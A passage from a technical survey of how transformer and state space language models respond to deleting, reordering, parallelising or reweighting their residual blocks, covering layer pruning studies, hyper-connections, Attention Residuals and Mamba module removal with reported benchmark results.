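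*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) tests the claim about difficulty with a task on relations between entities. In GPT-2 and Pythia models fine-tuned on the task, the result depended on the fine-tuning method. With a constrained method that preserved general language ability, easier problems did not lead to earlier plausible predictions. With a less constrained method they did, and the models used more layers to combine information for harder problems. Fixed depth may therefore be a result of general pretraining that enough further training can change.

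In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) locate the important computation in the middle layers. They built pairs of sequences that follow the same rule with different words, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", and trained a classifier to identify the rule from a block's contribution alone. Classifiers trained on one vocabulary transferred best to the other in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, where the individual words were also harder to identify. In Gemma 3 12B, removing attention heads that their information measure marked as combining information reduced accuracy more than removing random heads. Removing heads that mainly preserve information reduced it least.

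An experiment from December 2026 also supports the steep fall in attention's share. In *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026) took a small GPT-style model and, from a chosen depth upwards, switched off the attention that brings in context while leaving the MLPs running. Predictions generally changed less when the cut-off was later, though the depth at which attention stopped mattering differed between tokens of the same prompt.

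### Same shape, same representation, separate job

The two-number example shows that being modular in one of the three senses doesn't guarantee being modular in the others. Blocks f and g have the same shape: each is a two-by-two matrix with a single nonzero entry, and swapping the labels of the two coordinates turns f into exactly g. Yet replacement was the most damaging of the three edits.

Now suppose that f and g come from two separately trained models, and one model stores in its first coordinate what the other stores in its second. The blocks do the same job, and copying one over the other fails only because the models' representations don't match. A fixed linear map that swaps the coordinates makes the copy work. Stitching, which joins the lower part of one network to the upper part of another, relies on such a map. Belrose and colleagues describe the tuned lens as stitching an intermediate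 layer to the output matrix of the same model.

Within a single stack, blocks f and g read the same coordinates, so relabelling the coordinates does not make the blocks interchangeable. They have the same shape and compatible representations, but they do different things to the same information.

A researcher can check whether shapes match by reading a model's configuration file. Checking whether representations are compatible requires a measurement, such as how much the loss rises when a translator is moved to another depth. To show that a block does a separable job, the researcher has to remove it and test several abilities, because a block can be independent of its neighbours without having a distinct job. For example, the late blocks of Llama scarcely affect one another's contributions, but they all seem to adjust the same next-token probabilities, so none of them has an evident task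 of its own.

However, Csordás and colleagues found scattered pairs of blocks in Llama in which the later block relies heavily on the earlier one. They found these pairs by subtracting one block's contribution from the input of a single later block. In some pairs, the two blocks are far apart in the stack. The researchers compare these pairs to induction heads, which are pairs of attention heads that continue a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence. Deleting either block would end the job that the two do together.

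### Models that change the sum

Some designers consider the fixed, equally weighted sum a flaw and have replaced it. The blocks in their models still read from a stream and write to it, but there is no longer one obvious way to define skipping or moving a block.

Hyper-connections, introduced in 2024, carry several parallel streams, usually four, in place of one. With the streams stacked as the rows of a matrix x_l, a layer computes

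```
x_{l+1} = H_res x_l + H_post^T f(H_pre x_l)
```

H_pre combines the streams into one input vector for the layer, H_post distributes the layer's output among the streams, and H_res mixes the streams with one another. In the ablation by Xie and colleagues, the three together lowered the training loss by 0.027, of which H_res alone accounted for 0.022.

The mixing matrix also causes problems. An ordinary stack carries an early signal forward unchanged, but here the signal is multiplied by every later H_res matrix. A gain of only 1.1 per layer compounds to a factor of 3,000 after 84 layers. Xie and colleagues measured peak gains of about that size in a model with 27 billion parameters, and the loss jumped unexpectedly around training step 12,000.

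Their remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections, requires H_res to have no negative entries and every row and column to sum to 1. For instance, two streams with values 4 and 0 might become 3 and 1, which moves information between them but preserves their mean. A product of such matrices has the same properties, so the gain stays bounded at any depth. With four streams, training took 6.7% longer. *mHC-SSM* (2026) applies the constrained design to state space language models, which is possible because the equation doesn't depend on what f contains.

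Deleting a layer from such a model can mean either setting the output of f to zero while keeping the mixing by H_res, or skipping the whole layer, including the mixing. The two edits are the same in an ordinary residual stack, where H_res is the identity matrix.

Attention Residuals deal with the shrinking of late contributions directly. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, from the Kimi team at the Chinese company Moonshot, replace the plain sum with a weighted one. If v_0 is the embedding and v_i the output of an earlier sublayer, then sublayer l reads

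```
a_l = Σ_i α_{l,i} v_i,   α_{l,i} = softmax over i of (q_l · RMSNorm(v_i))
```

The query q_l is a learned vector, specific to the sublayer and the same for every token. The weights still differ between tokens because the outputs that q_l is compared with differ. The weights always add up to 1, so the sublayer's input doesn't grow simply because more sublayers have run.

*Depth Memory* (2026) notes that the full version has to keep every earlier output in memory, even while the model is generating text. Chen and colleagues therefore also offer Block Attention Residuals, where "block" means a run of several blocks. Outputs within a run are added as usual, and the softmax weights the totals. Chen's team trained a 48-billion-parameter model with this version on 1.4 trillion tokens and found that the outputs had more even magnitudes across depth. Raschka, in an explainer also titled *Attention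 Residuals*, puts the overhead at about 4% in training and 2% in use. He reports that the model matched or beat an otherwise identical one with ordinary residuals on every reported benchmark.

The design has since spread to larger models. Moonshot used it in Kimi K3, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. The company credits several changes together with making training about 2.5 times as efficient, so how much of the gain came from Attention Residuals is unknown. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model that applies the softmax to groups of four consecutive transformer blocks.

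Attention Residuals also complicate deletion, because deleting one output can change the weights on the others, which does not happen in an ordinary stack. Suppose a sublayer reads four earlier outputs with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Removing the first from the softmax amplifies the other three, whose weights rise to 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17. If a researcher instead sets the first output to zero but leaves it in the softmax, its score becomes zero, and a score of zero still receives some of the weight.

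In the two models tested in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026), the learned weights alone did not show which depths each sublayer uses. To find out which sources mattered to the output, the researchers had to mask groups of them, rescale the remaining weights and measure the effect. The first model was an ordinary transformer to which they had attached routing weights with a preset preference for recent sources. Its weights looked informative but only reproduced the preset schedule. The second model was trained from scratch with Block Attention Residuals, and masking revealed three effects, each confined to particular sublayers and depths.

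## Deleting blocks

To delete block l from an ordinary stack, a researcher passes its input on unchanged, so that x_{l+1} = x_l, and leaves all other weights alone. The researcher then runs the edited model on test text and can measure the rise in perplexity, the KL divergence from the original model, the share of positions where the most probable token stays the same, or benchmark scores. Repeating this for each block, one at a time, shows how the effect of deletion varies with depth. Engineers use deletion to make models smaller and faster and call it layer pruning, while interpretability researchers use it to find out what a block does and call it ablation.

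### Choosing which blocks to remove

Choosing several blocks to remove together is a search problem. A 64-block model has about 48 trillion possible sets of 14 blocks, too many to test. Of the available shortcuts, one-shot ranking takes the least compute. It scores every block once in the intact model and removes the 14 with the lowest scores, ignoring interactions between blocks. If blocks 20 and 21 write the same information to the stream and either is enough, each looks expendable while the other is present, so the ranking may remove both.

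Greedy search tries deleting each of the 64 blocks, removes the one whose absence does the least harm, and repeats the test on the remaining blocks after each removal. Once block 20 is gone, the new measurements show that deleting block 21 would be harmful, so the search keeps it. Fourteen rounds take 64 + 63 + … + 51 = 805 evaluations, and the result may not be the best set because the search never puts a block back. Other researchers remove one consecutive run of blocks, so blocks that were not adjacent meet in only one place. Some use the results of swaps to guide the choice.

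### Zero, the mean, or half a block

Skipping a block sets its contribution to zero, but zero may be an unusual value for that block. Suppose a block adds (10, 1) to the stream at half of all positions and (10, −1) at the other half. Later blocks learned their weights with the 10 always present. Skipping the block removes the 10 as well as the varying second number, so the later blocks get inputs unlike any they had in training.

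Mean ablation instead substitutes the block's average contribution over a dataset, here (10, 0):

```
zero:  x_{l+1} = x_l
mean:  x_{l+1} = x_l + average of f_l(x_l)
```

Mean ablation removes only the information that differs between tokens. If zeroing does great damage and mean ablation does little, the later blocks depend on the constant offset and hardly use what the block computes from the text. Mean ablation is therefore better for studying a block's function, while zeroing shows directly whether an engineer can leave the block out. But the mean in this example, (10, 0), is a vector the block never produces. Inserting the contribution from a different prompt, a form of activation patching, avoids this problem.

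A researcher can also remove just one sublayer:

```
attention removed:  x' = x + MLP(Norm(x))
MLP removed:        x' = x + Attention(Norm(x))
```

If a transformer block runs attention and then the MLP in sequence, the MLP still runs after attention is deleted, but its input lacks whatever attention would have added. In Pythia models, the two sublayers receive the same input in parallel, so deleting one doesn't change the other's input in that block. The same edit can therefore have different side effects in different models.

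### Deleting and swapping single blocks

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied 16 decoder-only transformers from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters and 12 to 48 blocks. They tested the models on one million tokens in random sequences from the Pile, a large mixed corpus. In the four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, they skipped each block, one at a time, and separately swapped each pair of neighbouring blocks. They skipped a block by zeroing its output rather than replacing it with its mean, so that deletions would be comparable with swaps. For example, the deletion matching the swapped order 1-2-4-3-5 was 1-2-4-5.

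The edited models kept 72 to 95% of the original top predictions without retraining, apart from a few catastrophic cases at the ends of the stack. Deleting or moving the first block ruined every model. The predictions spread over the vocabulary with very high entropy, rather than collapsing onto one repeated token. Lad and colleagues regard the first block as an extension of the embedding, because it converts token vectors into the form the rest of the stack uses.

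The two families respond differently to swapping the last two blocks. GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions, while some of the others gave high-entropy output, much as they did without the first block. This difference is consistent with Garcia's estimates, in which the last block's Jacobian norm is far larger in Pythia-410M than in GPT-2-Medium.

Throughout the middle of the stack, swapping two neighbouring blocks did less harm than deleting one of them. Lad and colleagues take this as a sign that some operations in neighbouring blocks commute, meaning their order makes no difference. The pattern looked similar on HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text), ARC-Easy (school science questions) and LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage).

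### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues also compared the streams at different depths by measuring whether inputs that lie close together at one depth also do so at another. Groups of neighbouring depths had similar representations. Based on this and several other measurements, they propose that transformers work in four stages.

They call the first stage detokenization. Early attention heads attend mostly to the few preceding tokens, and attention becomes less local with depth. To study individual heads, they built 16-token inputs whose last four tokens made up one word, such as "refurbishments", and compared them with inputs without such a word. One early head in Pythia-2.8B moved information from the first parts of the word to the last part, but showed no such pattern in the comparison inputs.

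In the second stage, feature engineering, the blocks build up information about meaning. The researchers trained linear classifiers to decide whether a word such as "bank" has the same sense in two sentences. Accuracy rose through the early blocks, peaked near the middle and then declined. At the same depths, the logit lens still gave high-entropy distributions over the next token, so the information was in the residual stream before the prediction had narrowed.

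The third stage, prediction ensembling, starts around the midpoint, where "prediction neurons" begin to appear. These are MLP neurons whose output weights strongly raise the logits of particular tokens, and they are most common at about 85% of the depth. The researchers picked 32 prediction and suppression neurons from GPT-2 XL and trained classifiers on their activations to tell whether the next token would end in "-ing". Groups of prediction neurons did better than any single neuron, and some groups were more accurate than the model itself.

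In the last stage, residual sharpening, "suppression neurons" that lower the logits of particular tokens outnumber prediction neurons. The MLP contributions also grow in norm. Running five consecutive late blocks twice lowered the entropy of the final distribution, as expected from this account.

The deletion results alone support a coarser division into a fragile start, a tolerant middle and, in some models, a fragile end. Feature engineering and prediction ensembling both fall in the tolerant middle, so the evidence for a border between them comes from neuron counts and classifiers. Classifiers, like the lenses, can detect information that later blocks do not use. Lad and colleagues describe the borders as approximate and note that several stages may overlap in one block and that individual tokens may go through the stages differently.

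### Removing runs of deep blocks

Pruning research on language models began with smaller models that read text in both directions. *On the effect of dropping layers of pre trained transformer model* reports removing up to 40% of the layers of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet while keeping up to 98% of their performance on language-understanding tasks, and finds that the lower layers mattered most.

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, applied the idea to seven decoder-only models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. To remove n consecutive blocks, they looked for the run whose input and output point in the most similar directions:

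```
d = (1/π) arccos( x_l · x_{l+n} / (‖x_l‖ ‖x_{l+n}‖) )
```

They computed this angular distance at the last token of each text, where the stream can contain information from all the preceding tokens, and averaged it over many texts. The distance is 0 for vectors in the same direction and 0.5 for vectors at right angles. They then removed the run with the smallest distance and "healed" the model with brief fine-tuning on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text. The fine-tuning method, QLoRA, keeps the existing weights frozen at low precision and trains small matrices added to them.

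On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, accuracy stayed almost flat as more blocks were removed, then dropped abruptly to the 25% expected from guessing. The drop came after removing 45 to 55% of the blocks in Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and about 20% in the Qwen models. After healing, the loss on web text rose slowly and steadily, with no jump where MMLU accuracy dropped.

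Deep blocks usually had the smallest angular distances, except in runs that included the last block. Gromov and colleagues therefore tried a simpler rule, removing the deepest blocks but keeping the last one. Without healing, this did badly even when few blocks were removed, but healing brought the results close to those of the similarity search. The researchers conclude that healing repairs the mismatch where the blocks were removed and does not teach the model new knowledge. That is plausible, given how little training it took.

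They also tested what the deep blocks do. In Llama-2-70B, removing any number of blocks immediately lowered accuracy on GSM8K and HellaSwag. But on a version of MMLU in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, accuracy stayed flat over the first removals, as it did on the ordinary version. Having to write many tokens was therefore not enough to cause failure, and the researchers suggest that deep blocks serve complex computation more than stored knowledge. The evidence for this is fairly weak. The intact model scored only about 43% on the written-out version, against 69% on the ordinary one, so its accuracy had less room to fall. HellaSwag accuracy also dropped immediately, even though HellaSwag is a multiple-choice test of common sense that needs no long calculation.

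### What a similarity score measures

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, rank single blocks by a related score, block influence:

```
BI_l = 1 − average cosine similarity between x_l and x_{l+1}
```

One method averages each block's score over texts and token positions, then deletes the lowest-scoring blocks in one step. Removing 9 of the 32 blocks from Llama-2-7B reduced its average over 13 benchmarks from 47.8 to 41.2. MMLU fell only from 45.4 to 44.0, but the score on XSum, which tests one-sentence summaries of news articles, fell from 19.4 to 0.7. In a version of the model with 4-bit weights, deleting the same number of blocks raised perplexity from 8.0 to 40.8 but barely changed MMLU (43.2 before, 43.4 after), so testing only on MMLU would miss the damage.

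The score depends on how much a block turns the stream. If a contribution is at right angles to the stream and r times as long, then

```
BI = 1 − 1/√(1 + r²) ≈ r²/2
```

A contribution one tenth as long as the stream scores about 0.005. Scores fall with depth even in an untrained model, because the stream grows. If all contributions are equally long and at right angles to one another, the one added after 10 others scores 0.047, and the one added after 60 scores 0.008. Men and colleagues derive the same trend for randomly initialized models with pre-normalization. A low score therefore shows that a contribution is short compared with the stream, but a short vector can still determine which of two tokens the model predicts if the output matrix is sensitive to its direction. A contribution parallel to the stream scores zero whatever its length, although it reduces the effect of everything added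 later.

The score has some practical use, since Men and colleagues found that deleting higher-scoring blocks generally did more damage. The last block matters more than their argument from stream growth implies. Deleting it raised Llama-2-7B's perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37. Deleting only its MLP raised perplexity to 12.35, while deleting only its attention raised it to 7.65. Men and colleagues suggest that the final MLP works as part of the output classifier.

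Results can also vary greatly with how researchers use similarity to choose blocks. In *What Matters in Transformers?*, He, Sun and colleagues (2024) scored each block of Llama-2-70B and removed the 16 lowest-scoring of its 80 blocks, which reduced its MMLU score from 68.5 to 29.3. Gromov and colleagues could remove twice as many consecutive blocks from the same model before its MMLU score collapsed. Healing made only a modest difference to their MMLU results, so the choice of blocks is the likelier explanation. When He and colleagues instead removed 16 MLPs or 16 attention sublayers, ranking each type separately, the model scored 69.1 and 68.5 respectively. The 16 blocks they removed probably included at least one that MMLU performance depends on.

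### Attention and MLP sublayers

The main finding of He et al. is that attention sublayers are much easier to remove than MLPs. They measured how similar the residual stream was before and after each sublayer, then removed the sublayers with the highest similarity all at once, without retraining. They averaged accuracy over eight short-answer benchmarks.

| Removed | Llama-2-13B (40 blocks) | Mistral-7B (32 blocks) |
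|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.2 | 70.3 |
| 8 whole blocks | 60.7 | 58.6 |
| 8 MLPs | 61.9 | 53.4 |
| 8 attention sublayers | 68.1 | 69.8 |

In Mistral, removing eight MLPs did more harm than removing eight whole blocks. This can happen because MLPs and blocks are ranked separately, so the ones removed may be at different depths. Removing eight attention sublayers shrinks a model less than removing eight MLPs, because attention sublayers have fewer parameters, but it sped up Llama-2-13B more, by a factor of 1.13 compared with 1.08. Removing attention sublayers also shrinks the key-value cache, which fell from 52 to 26 gigabytes when half of Llama-2-13B's attention sublayers were removed.

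An expanded version of the work, *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026), reports that Llama-3-70B ran 43.4% faster without half of its attention sublayers and lost 1.8 points of average accuracy. Smaller models lose more accuracy when the same share is removed. In the 2024 experiments, the accuracy of the 32-block Llama-3-8B fell from 67.6 to 65.8 without 12 attention sublayers, to 55.4 without 16 and to 38.6 without 20.

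The 2026 version gives three reasons why attention changes the stream so little: each position attends mainly to a few others, the vectors at different positions are already similar, and attention outputs are small. Removing MLPs, by contrast, makes tokens hard for the model to distinguish. He and colleagues found low importance scores for attention throughout the training of one 7-billion-parameter model, and even in models with random weights. They see this as evidence that the redundancy is inherent in attention. But an untrained model has no abilities to lose, so its scores can only reflect the size and direction of the updates.

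The benchmarks also limit the conclusion, because they consist mostly of short multiple-choice questions that hardly test retrieval from far back in a text. The deletions were mainly of deep attention sublayers, which Csordás and colleagues found add little in Llama 3.1 70B. The results are good evidence that large transformers have more deep attention than short questions require, but they do not show that long documents require as little. A hybrid model with only four attention blocks also has far fewer that it can do without.

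### Reasoning and long answers

A model answers a multiple-choice question by comparing the probabilities of a few given options, but to write out a solution it has to choose hundreds or thousands of tokens one after another. If an edited model agrees with the original on 95% of tokens and disagreements are independent, ten tokens in a row match 60% of the time. At 72% agreement, they match less than 4% of the time. Many disagreements are harmless changes of wording, but others produce wrong digits.

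*Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference between tasks by following the error through the model. Pruning disturbs the stream and the logits only moderately. The softmax then enlarges the disturbance, which persists from token to token during generation. Because the softmax exponentiates the logits, an error of 0.5 in the difference between two logits changes the ratio of their probabilities by a factor of 1.65. In a multiple-choice question, the probabilities of the answer options stay comparatively stable, so the options often keep their ranking.

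Accumulating errors can't be the whole explanation, however. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed single blocks from 7- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen, Llama and Mistral models. Deleting certain blocks sharply lowered scores on GSM8K and on HumanEval+, a programming test, but affected summaries less. The depths of these blocks differed between models and tasks. The researchers then gave the edited models 200 problems of the form "What is (7 + 5) − 6?" and checked only the first token of the answer, so there was no written reasoning in which errors could accumulate. Deleting blocks near the middle of Llama still caused large drops in accuracy, which means the deletions had damaged the arithmetic itself.

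The code errors were similarly specific. Without block 23, Qwen produced many more unbalanced parentheses. Pruning is well known to cause repetitive text, but the repetition often did not coincide with the failures. Mistral without block 24 gave valid answers and then rambled, but its scores did not drop correspondingly. Qwen and Llama failed at mathematics and programming while writing largely normal prose.

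Shrestha and colleagues also tested how much performance retraining can recover. They removed a quarter of the blocks and fine-tuned the pruned models on answers generated by the intact models. At best, Llama regained 91% of its original score on multiple-choice tests but only 63% on generative ones. In a more favourable test, they trained all the weights of the pruned models on solutions to GSM8K training problems and measured accuracy on the GSM8K test set.

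| Model | Intact | Pruned | Best after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.1% | not given | 11.3% |

Much more training may not close the gap either. Minitron, a version of Llama-3.1-8B with half its depth, was trained on 94 billion tokens after pruning. After further fine-tuning on model-written answers, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K, about half the intact model's score. Shrestha and colleagues consider this only suggestive, because Minitron's developers used a different pruning method and different data.

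Deleting blocks impairs long reasoning even more. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, removed one to three blocks from two models trained to reason at length, Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B. They let the models write between 512 and 8,192 tokens of reasoning before answering competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. An intact model becomes more accurate with more tokens. Qwen3-8B gained little from the extra tokens with two or three blocks missing, and s1.1-7B was already badly impaired with one missing. Sampling up to 32 solutions per problem did not restore the original accuracy.

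Wang and colleagues report inconsistent results for Qwen3-8B with one block missing. They say in one place that its accuracy on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, collapses, and in another that it still benefits from longer reasoning. The failure is clearer with more blocks missing. With only one block missing, s1.1-7B correctly found the prime 17 on one problem, then repeated the same statement about divisibility until it reached its token limit. Fine-tuning on 10,000 worked solutions helped most when two or three blocks were missing, but the gap to the intact model still widened as the token allowance grew.

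These experiments complicate Gromov and colleagues' view that deep blocks are used for reasoning and shallower blocks for knowledge. Arithmetic in Llama depended on blocks near the middle, and the blocks critical for programming were at different depths in Qwen and Mistral. Reasoning uses many parts of the stack, and in a long solution each missing part has many chances to cause an error.

### Mamba blocks and state space modules

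State space models can also lose blocks and still work. Men and colleagues removed a quarter of Mamba-2.8B's blocks, chosen by block influence, and the model kept 90% of its average benchmark score, compared with 73% for RWKV-7B. Part of this difference arises because the intact Mamba model already scored close to chance on MMLU and several other tests, so those scores had little room to fall. But on HellaSwag, where both models started well above chance, Mamba fell from 61.8 to 52.4 and RWKV from 66.0 to 39.7, so RWKV does seem more sensitive to block removal.

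Muñoz and colleagues use greedy search. Their Mamba-Shedder algorithm goes through the following steps:

1. Delete each remaining block in turn and measure the model's perplexity on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers.
2. Permanently remove the block whose absence gives the lowest perplexity.
3. Repeat until the chosen number of blocks is gone.

The same procedure can remove only the SSM module, which contains the recurrence, and leave the surrounding gated MLP and short convolution in place. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks, without retraining.

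| Removed | Mamba-2.8B | Mamba2-2.7B | Zamba2-2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.9 | 60.2 | 67.2 |
| 7 Mamba blocks | 57.7 | 56.2 | 60.5 |
| 14 Mamba blocks | 53.8 | 52.8 | 52.9 |
| 16 SSM modules | 49.8 | 59.8 | 66.4 |
| 24 SSM modules | 44.1 | 55.5 | 64.7 |

Mamba-2.8B and Mamba2-2.7B have 64 blocks each, and Zamba2, a hybrid that uses Mamba-2 blocks, has 54. Deleting whole blocks harms Mamba-2.8B slightly less than Mamba2-2.7B, but deleting only the SSM modules harms it more. Removing 14 blocks raised perplexity on LAMBADA from 4.23 to 7.51 in Mamba-2.8B and from 4.10 to 11.53 in Mamba2-2.7B.

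The evidence that Mamba-2 models better tolerate losing SSM modules is stronger than the evidence that original Mamba models better tolerate losing whole blocks. Falcon-Mamba-7B, a larger model built from original Mamba blocks, lost 7.9 points when 15 of its 64 blocks were removed, about as much as Mamba2-2.7B lost when 14 were removed. The original design's advantage in block removal may therefore be limited to one model. The difference for SSM modules is much larger and appears in all four models. When 20 modules were removed, the two models with original Mamba blocks lost 12.3 and 16.9 points, and the two with Mamba-2 blocks lost 1.6 and 1.5.

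The averages also hide a large loss in Mamba2-2.7B. Deleting 24 SSM modules lowered its accuracy on LAMBADA from 69.7 to 43.4, about the same as Mamba-2.8B's 44.4. Its average on the other six tests fell only from 58.6 to 57.5. The last word of a LAMBADA passage depends on the wider context, and the model needs its recurrence to use that context, while most questions in the other tests are short. The small drop on those tests therefore doesn't mean that a third of Mamba-2's recurrences do nothing.

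Zamba2 kept more of its average score when the search could remove smaller pieces. Cutting about 10% of the parameters by removing whole Mamba and transformer blocks reduced the average from 67.2 to 57.6. At about the same reduction, the average was 64.5 when the search could remove attention and MLPs separately, and 66.3 when it could also narrow the MLPs. After a further 18 SSM modules were removed, two passes of fine-tuning brought the average back to 67.0. Zamba2's 14.3-point loss without 14 Mamba blocks is the largest of the three models, but it started with the highest score, and all three end up at almost the same score.

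Muñoz and colleagues suggest that the restricted recurrence of Mamba-2 explains its different sensitivities, but their comparison is not enough to establish this. The two pure Mamba models are nearly the same size and were trained on the same amount of the same data, which rules out some other explanations. However, Mamba-2 also differs from Mamba in its decay factors, state size, normalization and the way it computes its coefficients. Finding the cause would require training models that differ in only one of these respects, several times each.

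The experiments also don't settle whether greedy search is worth the extra computation. Deleting 13 blocks chosen by one-shot ranking lowered Mamba-2.8B's scores by 6.1 points on HellaSwag and 5.9 on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. Deleting 14 blocks chosen by greedy search lowered them by 8.5 and 4.2 points. The two research groups used different evaluation set-ups, but the hundreds of extra measurements in greedy search brought no obvious advantage on these tests.

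### Why little damage does not mean a block is unused

When a block is missing, later blocks may make up for part of what it would have added. Interpretability researchers call this self-repair, or the Hydra effect, after the mythical serpent that grew new heads in place of severed ones. If c_s is the contribution of the deleted block s, and c_l and c̄_l are the contributions of a later block before and after the deletion, then the final stream changes by

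```
−c_s + Σ_{l>s} (c̄_l − c_l)
```

Suppose block s normally adds 2 to the logit for "Paris" directly. When the block is deleted, later blocks add 1.5 more to that logit than before, so the total falls by only 0.5. This drop measures the effect of losing the block after later blocks have compensated, and here it is a quarter of the block's direct effect.

Some compensation needs no learned mechanism, because the final normalization rescales the stream. If a contribution of length 3 is at right angles to the rest of the stream, which has length 4, the complete stream has length 5. Removing the contribution reduces the length to 4, so the normalization scales up everything else by a quarter. Lad and colleagues mention self-repair as a possible reason why middle blocks are so easy to remove. Self-repair is less likely to explain why the late blocks of Llama 3.1 70B are easy to remove, because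 Csordás and colleagues found that skipping one barely changes the later contributions.

Averages can also hide a block's function. If deleting a block raises the loss by 5 on only one token in a thousand, perhaps a closing bracket in a program, the average loss rises by 0.005 and perplexity by half a percent, which looks like noise. A test consisting of such tokens would show a severe failure. Shrestha and colleagues found the effect of block 23 on Qwen's parentheses because they sorted the code errors by type.

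Researchers can reduce this risk by testing a deletion on several kinds of task, including long generation, and by reporting the worst results along with the average. They can also test for redundancy by deleting blocks in pairs. If deleting either block alone does little damage but deleting both does a lot, each block was compensating for the loss of the other.

Severe damage from deleting a block also doesn't prove that the block did something complicated, because later blocks may simply receive a stream with the wrong offset or scale. Gromov and colleagues' simple rule of removing the deepest blocks gave very poor models at first, but good MMLU scores after a short period of training, called healing. Most of the damage came from a mismatch that this training could repair.

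## Changing the order of blocks and copying one over another

Reordering blocks and copying one block's weights over another's keep the number of steps the same, unlike deletion. In the two-block example, copying did the most damage and swapping the least, and experiments on trained transformers have mostly given the same ranking.

### Rearranging the middle of the stack

Lad and colleagues swapped only neighbouring blocks. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, rearranged longer runs. The title compares each block to a painter who adds a few strokes to a canvas and passes it on. Most of their experiments use Llama-2-7B, which has 32 blocks, with its weights frozen. They left the first and last blocks in place and changed a run of blocks in the middle, widening the run step by step.

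They tested each version on ARC, HellaSwag, GSM8K, LAMBADA and WinoGrande, a test of pronoun resolution. They rescaled the scores so that 0 is chance and 1 is the intact model, then took the median. The table lists the edits from least to most harmful.

| Edit | How the middle blocks run |
|---|---|
| Looped parallel | All read the same input, their average output becomes the next input, and this happens three times |
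| Random order | One after another, shuffled (average of ten shuffles) |
| Reverse order | One after another, from last to first |
| Parallel | All read the same input once, and the next block receives their average output |
| Skip | Not at all |
| Middle repeat | The centre block runs in place of each of them |

Scores generally fell gradually as the run of edited blocks grew, but middle repeat soon reduced them to chance. Looped parallel was also the least harmful edit in the 24-block BERT-Large.

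Sun and colleagues suggest that random order does less harm than reversal because it keeps each pair of blocks in its original order half of the time, whereas reversal keeps none. This explanation fits Dherin and Munn's expansion, in which order first matters through interactions between pairs. Random order isn't always less harmful, though. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) reports the same edits on models that make predictions from tables of data. Across 60 datasets, shuffling the blocks lowered accuracy from 80.6% to 65.0%, while reversing them lowered it to 68.2%.

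Sun and colleagues infer that the middle blocks share a representation and that the first and last few use different ones. The cosine similarity between streams at different depths supports this. In Llama-2-13B, the depths fall into four groups: the first block, the next three, the long middle, and the last one or two. Similarity alone is weak evidence, because each block passes on the stream it received along with its own addition. The reordering results are better evidence. The model did better with the middle blocks in the wrong order than without them. If the displaced blocks could not use their new input, they would add only noise, and the model would do better without them. Sun and colleagues suspect that residual connections during training produce the shared representation, but they did not test models trained without such connections.

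### Tasks that depend on order

Under most of the edits, GSM8K and ARC scores fell fastest, while HellaSwag and WinoGrande scores fell more slowly. GSM8K was the only benchmark on which scores dropped abruptly when blocks ran in parallel. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024), a longer version of the paper, gives an example from Llama-2-7B with a few middle blocks running in parallel. The model correctly set up the calculation for the cost of three sets of clothes but then gave 3 × 16.50 as 50.50 and 3 × 42 as 142. This is only one example, but Shrestha and colleagues also found arithmetic errors after deleting blocks near the middle of a Llama model.

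The same version extends the tests to two more models. Mistral-7B behaved much like Llama-2-7B, but the edits harmed Pythia-6.9B more, especially reordering. Large Jacobian norms like those Garcia measured in the smaller Pythia-410M would have this effect.

Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, measured the perplexity of Llama-2-7B after similar edits. Shuffling ten blocks between positions 15 and 25 raised perplexity on their test text from 6.2 to 9.1, an impact they call surprisingly low. The model clearly still works, but its average loss rose by 0.38, so order matters even in the middle of the network, where edits do less damage.

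### Running blocks side by side

Averaging the outputs of parallel blocks also shrinks their contributions. If M blocks all read x, the average of their outputs is

```
x + (1/M) Σ_i f_i(x)
```

so each contribution enters at 1/M of its usual size. About M passes would restore the total. This may be why Sun and colleagues found that the best number of passes grew roughly in proportion to the number of parallel blocks.

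Calvo González and colleagues instead added the contributions at full size:

```
x + Σ_i f_i(x)
```

Running ten blocks between positions 17 and 27 in parallel raised perplexity to 9.3. Grouping the blocks from 4 to 29 into 13 pairs and running only the two blocks within each pair in parallel raised it to 9.1, even though this edit affected 26 blocks. The first-order analysis explains why pairing raises perplexity less. Each parallel pair loses one interaction, the second block's response to the first, so 13 pairs lose 13 interactions, while ten blocks in parallel contain 45 pairs and lose 45.

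This arrangement lets two GPUs compute the two halves of a pair at the same time. With 14 blocks paired, Llama-2-7B generated tokens up to 1.29 times as fast, and its MMLU score fell only from 45.8 to 45.3. With 18 blocks paired, MMLU fell to 35.2, while HellaSwag fell only from 78.2 to 73.7.

### Why many copies are worse than none

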